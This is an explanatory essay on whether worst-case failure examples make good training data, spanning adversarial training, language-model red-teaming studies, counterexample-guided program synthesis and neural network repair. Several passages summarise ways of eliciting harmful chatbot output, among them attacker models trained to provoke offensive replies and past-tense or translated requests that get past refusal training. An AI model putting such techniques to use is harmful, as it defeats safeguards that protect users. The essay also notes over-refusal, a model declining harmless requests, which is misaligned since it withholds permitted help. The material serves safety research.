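# Are worst-case failure examples good training data for AI safety?

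## What a failure witness is and why it might mislead a learner

A failure witness is a specific input on which a system demonstrably breaks a requirement. Engineers who prove properties of software call it a counterexample, and machine-learning researchers call it an adversarial example if someone built it to cause a mistake. Developers use witnesses to test a system before release. They also train on them, pairing each failing input with the correct response. Training on them assumes that the failures found by searching for the worst input resemble the failures that matter in use, or at least share causes with them.

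A search procedure is whatever finds failure witnesses, such as a solver, an attack that follows a network's gradients, a paid human adversary, or another model. The deployment distribution is the set of inputs a system receives in use and how often it receives each one. A realistic failure is one that ordinary users or actual attackers would plausibly cause in deployment.

### Three witnesses

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical requirement for an aircraft collision-avoidance system: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A solver, which works on a mathematical model of the system, can either prove that no encounter breaks this rule or produce one that does, specifying the positions and turns of both aircraft.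 That encounter is the witness, and counterexample-guided synthesis uses it directly to construct the next candidate program. The deployment distribution here is the traffic that pilots actually fly. Unless an engineer includes that traffic in the model, the solver may well return a manoeuvre that no pilot would make.

The best-known witnesses come from image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with photographs that a network labelled correctly and used an optimizer to find tiny changes in pixel values that would make the network output a label they chose. People could hardly see the changes, but the network labelled every altered picture in one published set "ostrich". Gradient attacks, which use the network's derivatives to decide how to change each pixel, are now the standard way to find such changes. A realistic failure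 of the same classifier might be mislabelling a bird photographed in bad light, or a picture someone doctored to get past a content filter.

The third example comes from red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions, a chatbot to answer them, and a classifier to flag the offensive answers. One question that drew an offensive answer was "If you were invisible, what would you do?", which any user might ask. So a collection of witnesses can be badly unrepresentative even when each witness in it is ordinary.

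These cases differ a good deal in how clearly a failure can be shown. The aircraft rule is exact. With altered photographs, researchers assume that a change too small to see doesn't affect the correct label. With the chatbot, whether a reply counts as a failure depends entirely on the classifier, and Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed one may produce many false positives. Language models' outputs are also random, so the same input can be a witness on one attempt and look harmless on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found queries that a model refused on most tries but answered with usable instructions on a few.

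### Two objectives

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs and correct answers, ideally the deployment distribution. The pair $(x,y)$ is one input with its correct answer, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over draws from $\mathcal{D}$, which weights each input by how often it occurs.

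Adversarial training means repeatedly searching for inputs on which the current model fails and training on them with the correct response. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, a form with a long history in robust optimization that they trace back to Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

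The new symbols are $\delta$, a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes that the adversary may make. For pictures, $\mathcal{S}$ is often the set of changes that alter no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches $\mathcal{S}$ for the change to each ordinary input $x$ that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average of those worst losses. In practice the two steps alternate, and the search starts again each time the model changes.

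The second formula still averages over $\mathcal{D}$, and it takes the worst case only among inputs the search can reach from each ordinary input. How much the deployment distribution affects training therefore depends on $\mathcal{S}$. If the search can return any input, as a red-teaming model roughly can, the starting point doesn't matter and the frequencies in $\mathcal{D}$ no longer constrain what the model trains on.

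Developers cannot average over the whole of $\mathcal{D}$, so they use a finite dataset instead. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) separate the two errors that result: the search may miss the worst change near a given prompt, and the dataset may not cover the prompts people write. They argue that research has concentrated on the first error, which would explain why a model trained to withstand elaborate attack strings can still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it.

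### What a search for severity returns

A search can skew the sample of failures it returns. Suppose a chatbot has exactly two kinds of failure, with unrelated causes. Failure A occurs on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests and has severity 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Failure B occurs on 1 in 10 million and has severity 0.9. If a developer runs a search that maximizes severity, it will return B every time.

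| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency on ordinary requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Severity | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected occurrences per billion requests | 100,000 | 100 |
| Drop in the ordinary failure rate after repairing only this one | about 99.9% | about 0.1% |
| Worst severity still open to an attacker after that repair | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Repairing B removes only 100 of the 100,100 failures, or about 0.1%. Weighted by severity, B still accounts for only about 0.15% of the expected harm. To contribute as much expected harm as A, B would have to be 1,000 times as severe. That can't happen on a scale from 0 to 1, but people fear that catastrophic failures could be that much worse, so the example isn't an argument for ignoring B.

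The result depends on what the search maximizes. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in testing safety-critical systems: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. On this chatbot, a search for the most likely failure would return A. An estimate of the probability of failure would be about 1 in 10,000, without identifying either failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) states that methods that search for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or the most severe.

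Red-teaming models show the same narrowing. When Perez and colleagues sampled questions from a language model, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning to elicit such replies, one version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran three training runs that rewarded an attacking model only for success. By the end, its attacks on a given topic were 61% to 63% as varied as the untrained attacker's, while its success rate on first attempts against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The study used fairly small open models and only 26 test behaviours. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) also report, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, that earlier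 methods could make attacks diverse or effective but rarely both.

A skewed collection of witnesses is also a poor guide to frequencies. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model, using releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. One method replayed a uniform sample of earlier conversations and let the new model write the next reply. The other used real prompts that OpenAI had kept because they had previously caused misbehaviour. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay got the direction right 92% of the time and the selected prompts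 54%, which is close to guessing. The study concerns forecasting, so it doesn't settle whether those prompts make good training data, but it does show that real users' prompts can misrepresent actual use when they are selected for being difficult.

### Who picks the inputs

The arguments so far against B assume that requests arrive at their ordinary frequencies. But an attacker who knows about B will type it deliberately, however rare it is among ordinary users. Once the developer repairs B, the attacker will switch to A and keep succeeding until the developer has repaired both. Starting with B, as the severity search did, was therefore right for defending against an attacker, but the search also needed to go on to A.

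Whether an input is realistic therefore depends on who picks it and what limits them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) classify attacks by whether the attacker chooses the starting input or must work from a given one, and by whether the result must be indistinguishable from the original, merely preserve its content, look unsuspicious, or meet no constraint. One real attacker they describe illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs to get past an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate heavy cropping, so the changes don't have to be invisible. A filter trained only against invisible changes is trained for a constraint this attacker doesn't face.

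Gilmer and colleagues observe that if attackers move first, committing to a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, their inputs form a distribution like any other, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If attackers can study the finished model and adapt, there is no fixed distribution to sample from. This is the best reason to search for failures rather than sample inputs, but it concerns attackers and doesn't support using witnesses as a stand-in for ordinary traffic.

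Comparisons with user data need the same care. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security vendor's research lab, compared the prompts in two standard attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Kaur found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries, but notes that the queries represent only ordinary use. The benchmark prompts could differ from ordinary queries and still resemble what attackers send, and no large public collection of real attacks exists to check.

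### What a skewed sample can still teach

The simplest argument for a skewed sample is that an unskewed one may contain no failures. Failure A, the common one, occurs once in 10,000 prompts. Kaur calculates that a failure this frequent has a 94.9% chance of never appearing in a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark. Failure B has roughly a 90% chance of not appearing in a million random conversations. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Over 10 million ordinary requests, failure B has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

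For measurement, statisticians can skew the sample on purpose and then correct for the skew, which Williams and colleagues propose for future work. Suppose a tester can make B 10,000 times as common as in real use, so that it turns up about once in 1,000 tests. Ten thousand tests then yield about ten occurrences, and weighting each by one ten-thousandth brings the estimate back to 1 in 10 million. The correction works only when the tester knows how strongly the procedure favoured each input. The tester usually doesn't know this for a gradient attack or a red-teaming model that has settled on one trick.

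Training can benefit without the correction if rare and common failures share a cause. The selection example assumes they don't. If one defect caused both A and B, fixing B could remove far more than 0.1% of ordinary failures.

Some evidence for shared causes comes from image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared worst-case changes with random noise, like the grain that a poor camera adds. Suppose a flat boundary separates correct answers from errors. For a small picture described by 3,072 numbers, noise that causes an error 1% of the time typically moves the picture a distance of 5.54, yet the nearest error is only 0.23 away. Random noise and worst-case changes reach the same region of errors, but the worst-case change takes the shortest route. Real networks came close to this prediction, and training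 against worst-case changes also made them more tolerant of noise.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found less encouraging results on a controlled visual task. Ordinary test errors lay near the true boundary between classes, where people also struggle, but adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they restricted the search to inputs the task could produce, about 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest looked like ordinary errors on difficult examples. These results can be reconciled with those of Ford and colleagues, who compared adversarial errors with errors in noise, whereas Kindermans and Staats compared them with errors on clean inputs. Whether a witness shares a cause with realistic failures seems to depend on which realistic failures it is compared with and how far the search could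 stray from real inputs.

### Two starting positions

On one view, witnesses are the most informative training data. A model learns little from a request it already handles well, because the loss is close to zero and training barely changes the parameters. With failure A, a developer would go through about 10,000 random requests to find one that was useful. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) apply this view to settings where one failure could be catastrophic. They argue that some failures never come up in ordinary training, so by default nothing corrects them. Szegedy and colleagues compared training on their altered pictures to hard-negative mining, an established computer vision practice that gives extra weight to the examples a model gets wrong. In an early trial on handwritten digits, a small network trained on altered pictures had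 a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard penalty on large weights.

The opposing view is that witnesses are oddities. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever find, so a sceptic can fairly ask why a model should be trained on them. Hu and colleagues argue that with a limited budget, prompts that are extremely unlikely to draw harmful output are less informative than prompts that are likely to. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most papers on defences against adversarial examples studied "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern.

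Training on witnesses might also do harm. A chatbot trained on thousands of questions about invisibility could learn to respond cautiously to the word but keep the habit that made its answers offensive. A search that maximizes a classifier's score also favors the classifier's mistakes as much as the chatbot's, so some of the "failures" may be acceptable replies that training then teaches the model to avoid.

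Both positions are reasonable as predictions, and they can be right about different systems. Three questions help to tell which one fits a given case:

- **Is the sample skewed?** This concerns the witnesses alone, before any training: how they differ from the failures that users or attackers cause, in kind and in frequency.
- **Does the repair reach failures found another way?** A model that resists the search it trained against may only have learned that search's habits. The usual check is a held-out attack, one of a kind that the developer kept out of training.
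- **Does ordinary behaviour change?** It may improve, stay the same or get worse. A common form of damage in chatbots is over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A heavily skewed sample can lead to a repair that works well beyond that sample, and a successful repair can still make the model worse on everyday requests. Small effects on ordinary behaviour also take a lot of data to detect. Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 ordinary story snippets to compare four versions of a filter for violent content. The filter should have caught 2,447 of the snippets. The best version missed two of these and the worst missed three.

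## Solver counterexamples in program synthesis and network repair

Learning from failure witnesses has its strongest guarantees in program synthesis, where software writes a program to meet a formal requirement. The standard method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, credit it to Solar-Lezama and colleagues, who proposed it in 2006 as a way to complete partly written programs. It runs as a loop:

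1. A learner proposes a candidate program that gives the right output on every example collected so far.
2. A verifier searches for an input on which the candidate breaks the requirement.
3. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds this witness to its examples and goes back to step 1.
4. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the candidate is the finished program.

The learner and the verifier are both usually general-purpose solvers that work on sets of logical constraints.

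### A small program worked by hand

An earlier workshop paper, Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, has an example small enough to follow on paper. The target program takes two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$. It outputs 1 if both lie between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise, so it accepts the nine points of a small square. The candidates are all programs of this form:

$$\text{output } 1 \text{ if } \alpha_x \le x \le \beta_x \text{ and } \alpha_y \le y \le \beta_y, \text{ otherwise output } 0$$

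The learner has to find the four edges of the rectangle. To keep the numbers small, suppose coordinates run only from −100 to 100. The learner starts with one correct example, the point (0, 0) with output 1, and always proposes the largest rectangle that fits its examples. The verifier returns the violating point nearest the origin.

| Round | Candidate accepts | Witness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
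| 1 | $x$ from −100 to 100, $y$ from −100 to 100 | (0, 2) | top edge drops to 1 |
| 2 | $x$ from −100 to 100, $y$ from −100 to 1 | (0, −2) | bottom edge rises to −1 |
| 3 | $x$ from −100 to 100, $y$ from −1 to 1 | (2, 0) | right edge moves to 1 |
| 4 | $x$ from −100 to 1, $y$ from −1 to 1 | (−2, 0) | left edge moves to −1 |
| 5 | $x$ from −1 to 1, $y$ from −1 to 1 | none | finished |

A rectangle that contains (0, 0) can exclude (0, 2) only by lowering its top edge. The first witness therefore corrects the output on 99 whole rows of the grid, or 19,899 points. It corrects so many points because every candidate is a rectangle. If the learner could propose any set of points, the same witness might correct only one.

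A less helpful verifier could return (0, 100), then (0, 99), and so on inwards. Synthesis would then take 396 witnesses, 99 for each edge, instead of four, and produce the same program.

### Which witnesses help

Programmers usually find a bug faster from the smallest failing input, or from one that resembles an input that works. Jha and Seshia asked whether such inputs would also help a learner. In their model, the learner receives a stream of inputs that the target program accepts, along with witnesses, which are inputs that its candidate program wrongly accepts. They measure a method's power by the classes of programs for which it is sure to settle on the correct program after finitely many examples. The question is only interesting for infinite classes, because each witness rules out at least one candidate, so the search through a finite class has to end.

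In one of their examples, a single witness can be enough to identify the target program. One candidate accepts every string of letters, and each of the others accepts every string except one. Correct examples alone can't identify the target, because there may always be an exception among the strings the learner hasn't seen. But if the learner proposes the program that accepts everything, the verifier either confirms it or returns the exception, which ends the search. The exception is one string out of infinitely many, so a random sample would almost certainly miss it.

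Minimal witnesses, the smallest in some fixed order, do not expand what a learner can eventually learn. Jha and Seshia prove this by showing that a learner with an ordinary verifier can find the minimal witness for itself. Suppose the verifier returns (0, 100) in the rectangle example. The learner can then submit programs that each accept one point, starting at the origin and working outwards. The nine points of the square pass and the tenth point, at distance 2, fails, so finding the minimal witness takes ten extra checks. Two methods that can eventually learn the same things may still differ a great deal in how long they take.

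History-bounded counterexamples do change what a learner can synthesize. Here the verifier may return only inputs smaller than the largest correct example so far, much as a tester might run a simulation no longer than the longest known good run. This restriction never helps a learner with unlimited memory, and it can hurt. Suppose the possible programs are those that accept the numbers from 0 up to some limit, plus one that accepts every number, and the target accepts 0 to 5. The program that accepts everything is wrong from 6 upwards, but no correct example is larger than 5, so the verifier never returns a counterexample. It would also return none if the target really did accept every number. Unless something tells the learner that the correct examples have run out, no rule for choosing candidates will succeed on the whole class. Jha and Seshia argue from the same class without the program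 that accepts everything. That version doesn't quite work, because a learner could succeed by always setting the limit to the largest correct example seen so far.

The restriction can help a learner with limited memory. Whether the verifier returns a given wrong input depends on how large the correct examples have been, so the learner can use the verifier's answers to recover facts about examples it had no room to store. Jha and Seshia conclude that, for such learners, each kind of witness handles some classes of programs that the other doesn't.

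They also ask how many examples a learner needs when the class is finite, using a measure called the teaching dimension:

$$TD(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ \min_{\tau\in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidate programs, $T(c)$ contains every sequence of labelled examples that fits only program $c$, and $|\tau|$ is the length of a sequence. The teaching dimension is the number of examples a perfectly helpful teacher would need for the hardest program in the class. The teacher would need six examples for the small square alone. Two opposite corners show that the rectangle is at least this large, and one point just beyond each edge shows that it is no larger.

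Jha and Seshia give the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of examples a synthesizer needs, whichever witnesses the verifier picks. The bound holds when the examples alone must identify the target. The run in the table used only five labelled inputs (four witnesses and one correct example) because the verifier's final answer confirmed a rectangle that the examples had not yet uniquely identified. Finding the shortest possible run is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

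### Why skew does no harm here

The four witnesses in the table are a very poor sample. The first candidate was wrong on 40,392 points all over the grid, but the verifier returned points right beside the square. Even so, the finished program is correct everywhere.

Solver counterexamples work well here partly because the requirement is exact. It must hold on every input, so repairing a failure is never wasted effort, however rare the input. The labels are also correct, so a counterexample rules out only wrong programs. If the counterexamples miss a region where the candidate fails, the final proof will fail and the verifier will return a point from that region.

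It also matters that the learner in synthesis treats its examples as constraints, so adding the same example a thousand times changes nothing. Training that minimizes an average loss would give that example a thousand times the weight, and the model may get worse on other inputs in order to fit it.

Jha and Seshia contrast these conditions with ordinary machine learning, where the data may be noisy, some errors are tolerable, there is no formal specification, and the aim is a low value of some cost function. Chatbot training lacks all the conditions that synthesis relies on. Nobody can write down exactly which replies are harmful, so a classifier or a paid worker labels them, sometimes wrongly. Developers stop when the search stops finding failures or the money runs out, which leaves the failures their search is bad at finding. Some CEGIS tools have a milder version of this problem, because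 their verifiers can find violations but can't prove that there are none. In chatbot training, even correctly labelled extra data can raise a model's error on ordinary inputs.

An exact requirement can also be incomplete. If the only requirement is that a program never accept a wrong input, a program that rejects everything satisfies it. Synthesis tools prevent this by including correct inputs that the program must accept. A chatbot trained only on requests it should refuse can likewise succeed in training by refusing everything, which is one cause of over-refusal.

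### Repairing a trained network

Network repair applies the same loop to a neural network. An engineer starts with a trained network that breaks a formal requirement and changes its parameters until it complies, while trying to keep its ordinary performance. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the task this way:

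$$\min_{\theta}\ J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x)) \ge 0\ \text{ for all } x\in\mathcal{X}$$

$J$ measures how badly the network does its ordinary job, for example by its training loss. The function $f$ is negative exactly when an output breaks the requirement, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs that the requirement covers. Adversarial training averages worst-case losses, so improvement on some inputs can offset failure on others. Here the requirement is a constraint, so no improvement in $J$ can make up for a violation.

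Nobody can check infinitely many constraints one at a time, so the repair loop keeps a finite list of witnesses. It finds parameters that minimize $J$ while satisfying the requirement on the listed inputs, runs a verifier on the result, and adds any new witness to the list. Boetius and colleagues prove that if the loop stops, the network meets the whole requirement and is at least a locally optimal solution of the full problem. The loop always stops in synthesis with a finite set of possible inputs, but a network's inputs are continuous, so the list of witnesses could in principle grow forever.

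Their simplest example has one parameter, $\theta$. The task is to minimize $|\theta|$ while keeping $\theta - x \ge 0$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $\theta = 1$.

Repair starts at $\theta = 0$, which violates the requirement for every $x$ above 0. A verifier that looks for the largest violation returns $x = 1$. Setting $\theta$ to 1, the smallest value that satisfies $\theta - 1 \ge 0$, removes every violation, so the repair finishes after one counterexample.

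Now let the verifier return any violation it likes, and suppose that in round $N$ it returns

$$x_N = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}$$

The first witness is 1/6, so $\theta$ moves to 1/6. The next three are 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, and $\theta$ moves to each in turn. After 98 rounds it has reached 0.49. Every witness is a real violation and every repair removes it, but $\theta$ never passes 1/2, and more than half of the allowed inputs still fail after any number of rounds.

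The worst witness works so well in this example because satisfying the requirement at $x = 1$ satisfies it everywhere else. By contrast, the two chatbot failures had unrelated causes, so repairing the more severe one left the common one untouched. The endless sequence also requires an unusually unhelpful verifier. If the verifier returned a random violating input each time, the distance between $\theta$ and 1 would halve on average in every round. After ten rounds, only about 0.1% of the allowed inputs would still fail. The loop would never terminate, but $\theta$ would soon be close enough to 1 for most purposes.

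Boetius and colleagues prove that counterexample-guided repair eventually stops for some simple models. With a linear model and a linear requirement, the worst violation always lies at a corner of the permitted region. There are finitely many corners, so repair must stop if the verifier always returns worst violations. A similar argument covers single neurons. For networks with unbounded inputs, they construct a case where repair never stops because the counterexamples and the parameters both grow without bound. They leave open whether repair always stops for ordinary networks with bounded inputs.

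### Worst violation or any violation

In practice, the choice of witness mattered much less than the example suggests. Boetius and colleagues repaired several kinds of network using the same verifier in two modes, one that stopped at the first violation it found and one that kept searching until it found the largest.

The first set of networks comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft and scores five options: stay on course, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. Staying on course must not be the least recommended option when the other aircraft is far away and slow, but 34 of the system's 45 networks violated this requirement. The second set started from a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with 97% test accuracy. Each requirement covered 25 training images,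 and changing their pixels by up to 0.03 each must not alter any image's label. Two smaller tasks involved predicting whether particles collide and looking up positions in a sorted list. Each ACAS Xu and digit repair had a three-hour limit.

| Networks | Repaired using the worst violation | Repaired using the first violation found | Median accuracy, worst | Median accuracy, first found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
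| ACAS Xu | 82.5% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 100% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Colliding particles | 90% | 90% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Sorted lists | 92% | 92% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

On the digit and aircraft networks, repair using the worst violation usually took fewer rounds. But finding the worst violation took so long that stopping at the first one was faster overall in most cases, and some worst-case repairs ran out of time. Some repairs failed because the network couldn't satisfy all the witnesses at once, but none showed the endless small steps of the one-parameter example. Boetius and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why repair with arbitrary witnesses stops so reliably.

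They also tried using a gradient attack to find counterexamples, running the verifier only once the attack found no more. On the digit networks, this was the fastest method in 70% of cases. On the aircraft networks, the attack generally found no violations, although the verifier could find them. An engineer who relied on the attack would have concluded that those networks were safe.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius et al., 2021), suggests the opposite. It reports that using the most severe violation its search could find led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first, but gives no figures for the comparison. The difference may be due to how much computation each search needed. *SpecRepair* used a fast optimizer with no guarantee of finding the true worst case, so continuing the search took little extra computation. The later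 study needed a complete search, which takes more computation, to be sure of finding the largest violation.

### What repair did to ordinary accuracy

SpecRepair, the tool that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues built, resumes the network's original training with a penalty for each witness:

$$\lambda(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\big(0,\,-c_i(\theta)\big)$$

The first term, $\lambda$, is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the network learning its ordinary task. The score $c_i$ is negative while witness $i$ still breaks the requirement, so a repaired witness adds no penalty. Each weight $\mu_i$ starts at 1 and doubles whenever its witness still fails after a round of training, so the penalties grow only as much as is necessary for the repair.

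| Network and repair | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, agreement with the original network | 100% by definition | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits, one image at a time | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Handwritten digits, ten images at once | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| Handwritten digits, 25 images at once | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 58.6% | 69.6% |

The digit network lost 1.8 percentage points when the tool made it robust around a single image, and more than four when the tool made it robust around ten or 25. Those are considerable losses for protecting so few images. The 25-image figure is also based on only three successful repairs out of four. The photograph network improved by 11 points, but it was a weak classifier before the repair, and the repair included more ordinary training. That training alone, without the witnesses, could explain the gain.

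Results depended heavily on how a tool removed the counterexamples. On the aircraft networks, a rival tool, nRepair, completed 29 of 36 repairs against SpecRepair's 28, but nRepair's repaired networks gave the same advice as the originals only 87.6% of the time. nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network and does not try to preserve the original scores.

A median can hide a large change in a single network. After SpecRepair, one aircraft network agreed with its original on only 14.5% of inputs, although its scores had moved by just 0.15 on average. Many of the scores were probably nearly tied, so small shifts changed which advice ranked first. Boetius and colleagues later repaired the same network twice with the same removal method. Agreement was again 14.5% when the counterexamples came from a fast optimizer, but 99.5% when they were the first violations the verifier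 found. Both repaired networks met the requirement, so the proof did not show that one of them had changed most of its advice.

The agreement figures are also a poor measure of how closely the networks would agree in real flight. The original training data were not public, so both studies compared networks on artificial inputs spread evenly over the permitted range. The later study used more than 24 million points for each network and left out the violations. Real encounters are not spread evenly, so a repaired network could in principle agree with the original on 99.5% of these inputs and still give different advice in common situations.

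The proof guarantees that no attack can succeed within the requirement, whatever method it uses, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the requirement. A digit network that is provably robust around 25 training images may be as fragile as before around a 26th. Boetius and colleagues say that specifications of this size are not practically relevant. They kept them small so that they could run 50 repairs with each search method.

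### Searching over scenes instead of pixels

Few drivers will ever encounter a carefully altered pattern of pixels, so researchers who test self-driving software often search over descriptions of a scene, such as the positions of the cars and the brightness of the day. A simulator then renders each description as an image. This ensures that every counterexample is at least a scene that someone could describe.

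*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for this kind of search. In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to start changing lanes 15 metres from them. The search varied the objects' positions, the car's speed and reaction time, and the broken-down vehicle's colour. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Orange cars are uncommon but do exist, and the counterexample suggests a cause that an engineer can act on.

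The same toolkit can start from a failure that has already happened. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2017, a driver turning left hit an autonomous car at an intersection where two lanes of stopped traffic hid each car from the other. Dreossi and colleagues wrote a short description of the accident, let the starting positions vary, and simulated many versions to see how early a warning from the intersection would have to come to prevent the crash.

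*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence among these studies for training on such witnesses. Its renderer placed one to three cars on a road background, choosing from 36 car models and 35 backgrounds, and varied the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the renderer placed the cars, it could label every picture automatically and correctly. A car detector trained on 1,500 random scenes was tested on 750 others, where it reached a precision of 98.5% (the share of its reported cars that were really there) and a recall of 98.4% (the share of real cars that it found).

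They then searched for scenes where either figure fell below 75%, using four methods:

- **Random search** draws scenes at random and keeps the failures.
- **Halton sampling** spreads its draws more evenly than chance would.
- **Cross-entropy sampling** learns from its earlier draws and concentrates on regions where it has found failures.
- **Random search with a distance rule** rejects failures that look too much like earlier ones.

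Each method supplied 750 witnesses for retraining and another 750 for testing. For comparison, the researchers trained a detector on cropped, flipped and blurred versions of the original pictures. The figures below are precision and recall, averaged over five runs.

| Added to the training data | Tested on failures from random search | Tested on failures from cross-entropy sampling |
|---|---|---|
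| Nothing | 61.7% / 74.3% | 37.2% / 48.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred pictures | 69.1% / 80.8% | 39.2% / 51.2% |
| Witnesses from random search | 76.3% / 86.7% | 58.9% / 72.4% |
| Witnesses from Halton sampling | 79.2% / 86.7% | 56.4% / 66.9% |
| Witnesses from cross-entropy sampling | 77.8% / 78.0% | 61.4% / 70.1% |
| Witnesses from random search with a distance rule | 75.2% / 86.4% | 60.6% / 72.0% |

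Random search samples scenes at random, which is also how the ordinary training and test scenes were chosen. The failures it finds therefore occur in roughly the same proportions as failures in this artificial world, and the first column of results measures how well each set of witnesses repairs ordinary failures.

Cross-entropy sampling returns a more skewed set of witnesses. On ordinary failures, training on them raised precision, the share of reported cars that were real, about as much as training on random witnesses did. Recall, the share of real cars the detector found, rose by less than four points, compared with more than twelve for random witnesses. On the cross-entropy failures, training on random witnesses worked nearly as well as training on cross-entropy witnesses and gave slightly higher recall. Every set of witnesses helped with failures from a different search, but the more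 representative set transferred better.

The gains are probably somewhat overstated. The test set contained only pictures the original detector got wrong, so almost any retrained detector would do better on it, because some of its mistakes would fall on other pictures. The results from retraining with cropped and flipped pictures give an idea of the size of this effect, and retraining with the witnesses did clearly better. A stricter comparison would add 750 new random scenes whether or not the detector failed on them, of which only seven or eight would be failures, since the failure rate on random scenes was about 1%. Without that comparison, it's hard to separate the value of failures from the value of new scenes.

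Concentrating the search did save data. Dreossi and colleagues looked for features that the failures shared, such as particular car models and cluttered backgrounds, and then searched only scenes with those features. In 10,000 attempts they found 329 failures, compared with 103 from random search. Retraining on 250 pictures from this narrower search gave 76.6% precision and 88.1% recall on a mixed set of failures, almost the same as retraining on 750 random witnesses.

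They also repeated the loop, each time searching for new failures of the retrained detector and adding them to the training set. The table shows the best detector from each round.

| Round | Search time | Precision on that round's new failures, before and after | Precision and recall on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 98.5% / 98.4% |
| 1 | about 6 hours | 69.6%, then 82.0% | 98.8% / 99.1% |
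| 2 | about 14 hours | 59.2%, then 82.2% | 99.0% / 99.4% |
| 3 | about 26 hours | 53.1%, then 87.9% | 99.7% / 99.7% |

Ordinary performance improved along with performance on the failures, but the detectors trained in round 3 lost some of the earlier gains. On the failures from round 1, the best detector from round 2 had a precision of 86.5%, while the four from round 3, which were trained with different numbers of witnesses, scored between 71% and 84%.

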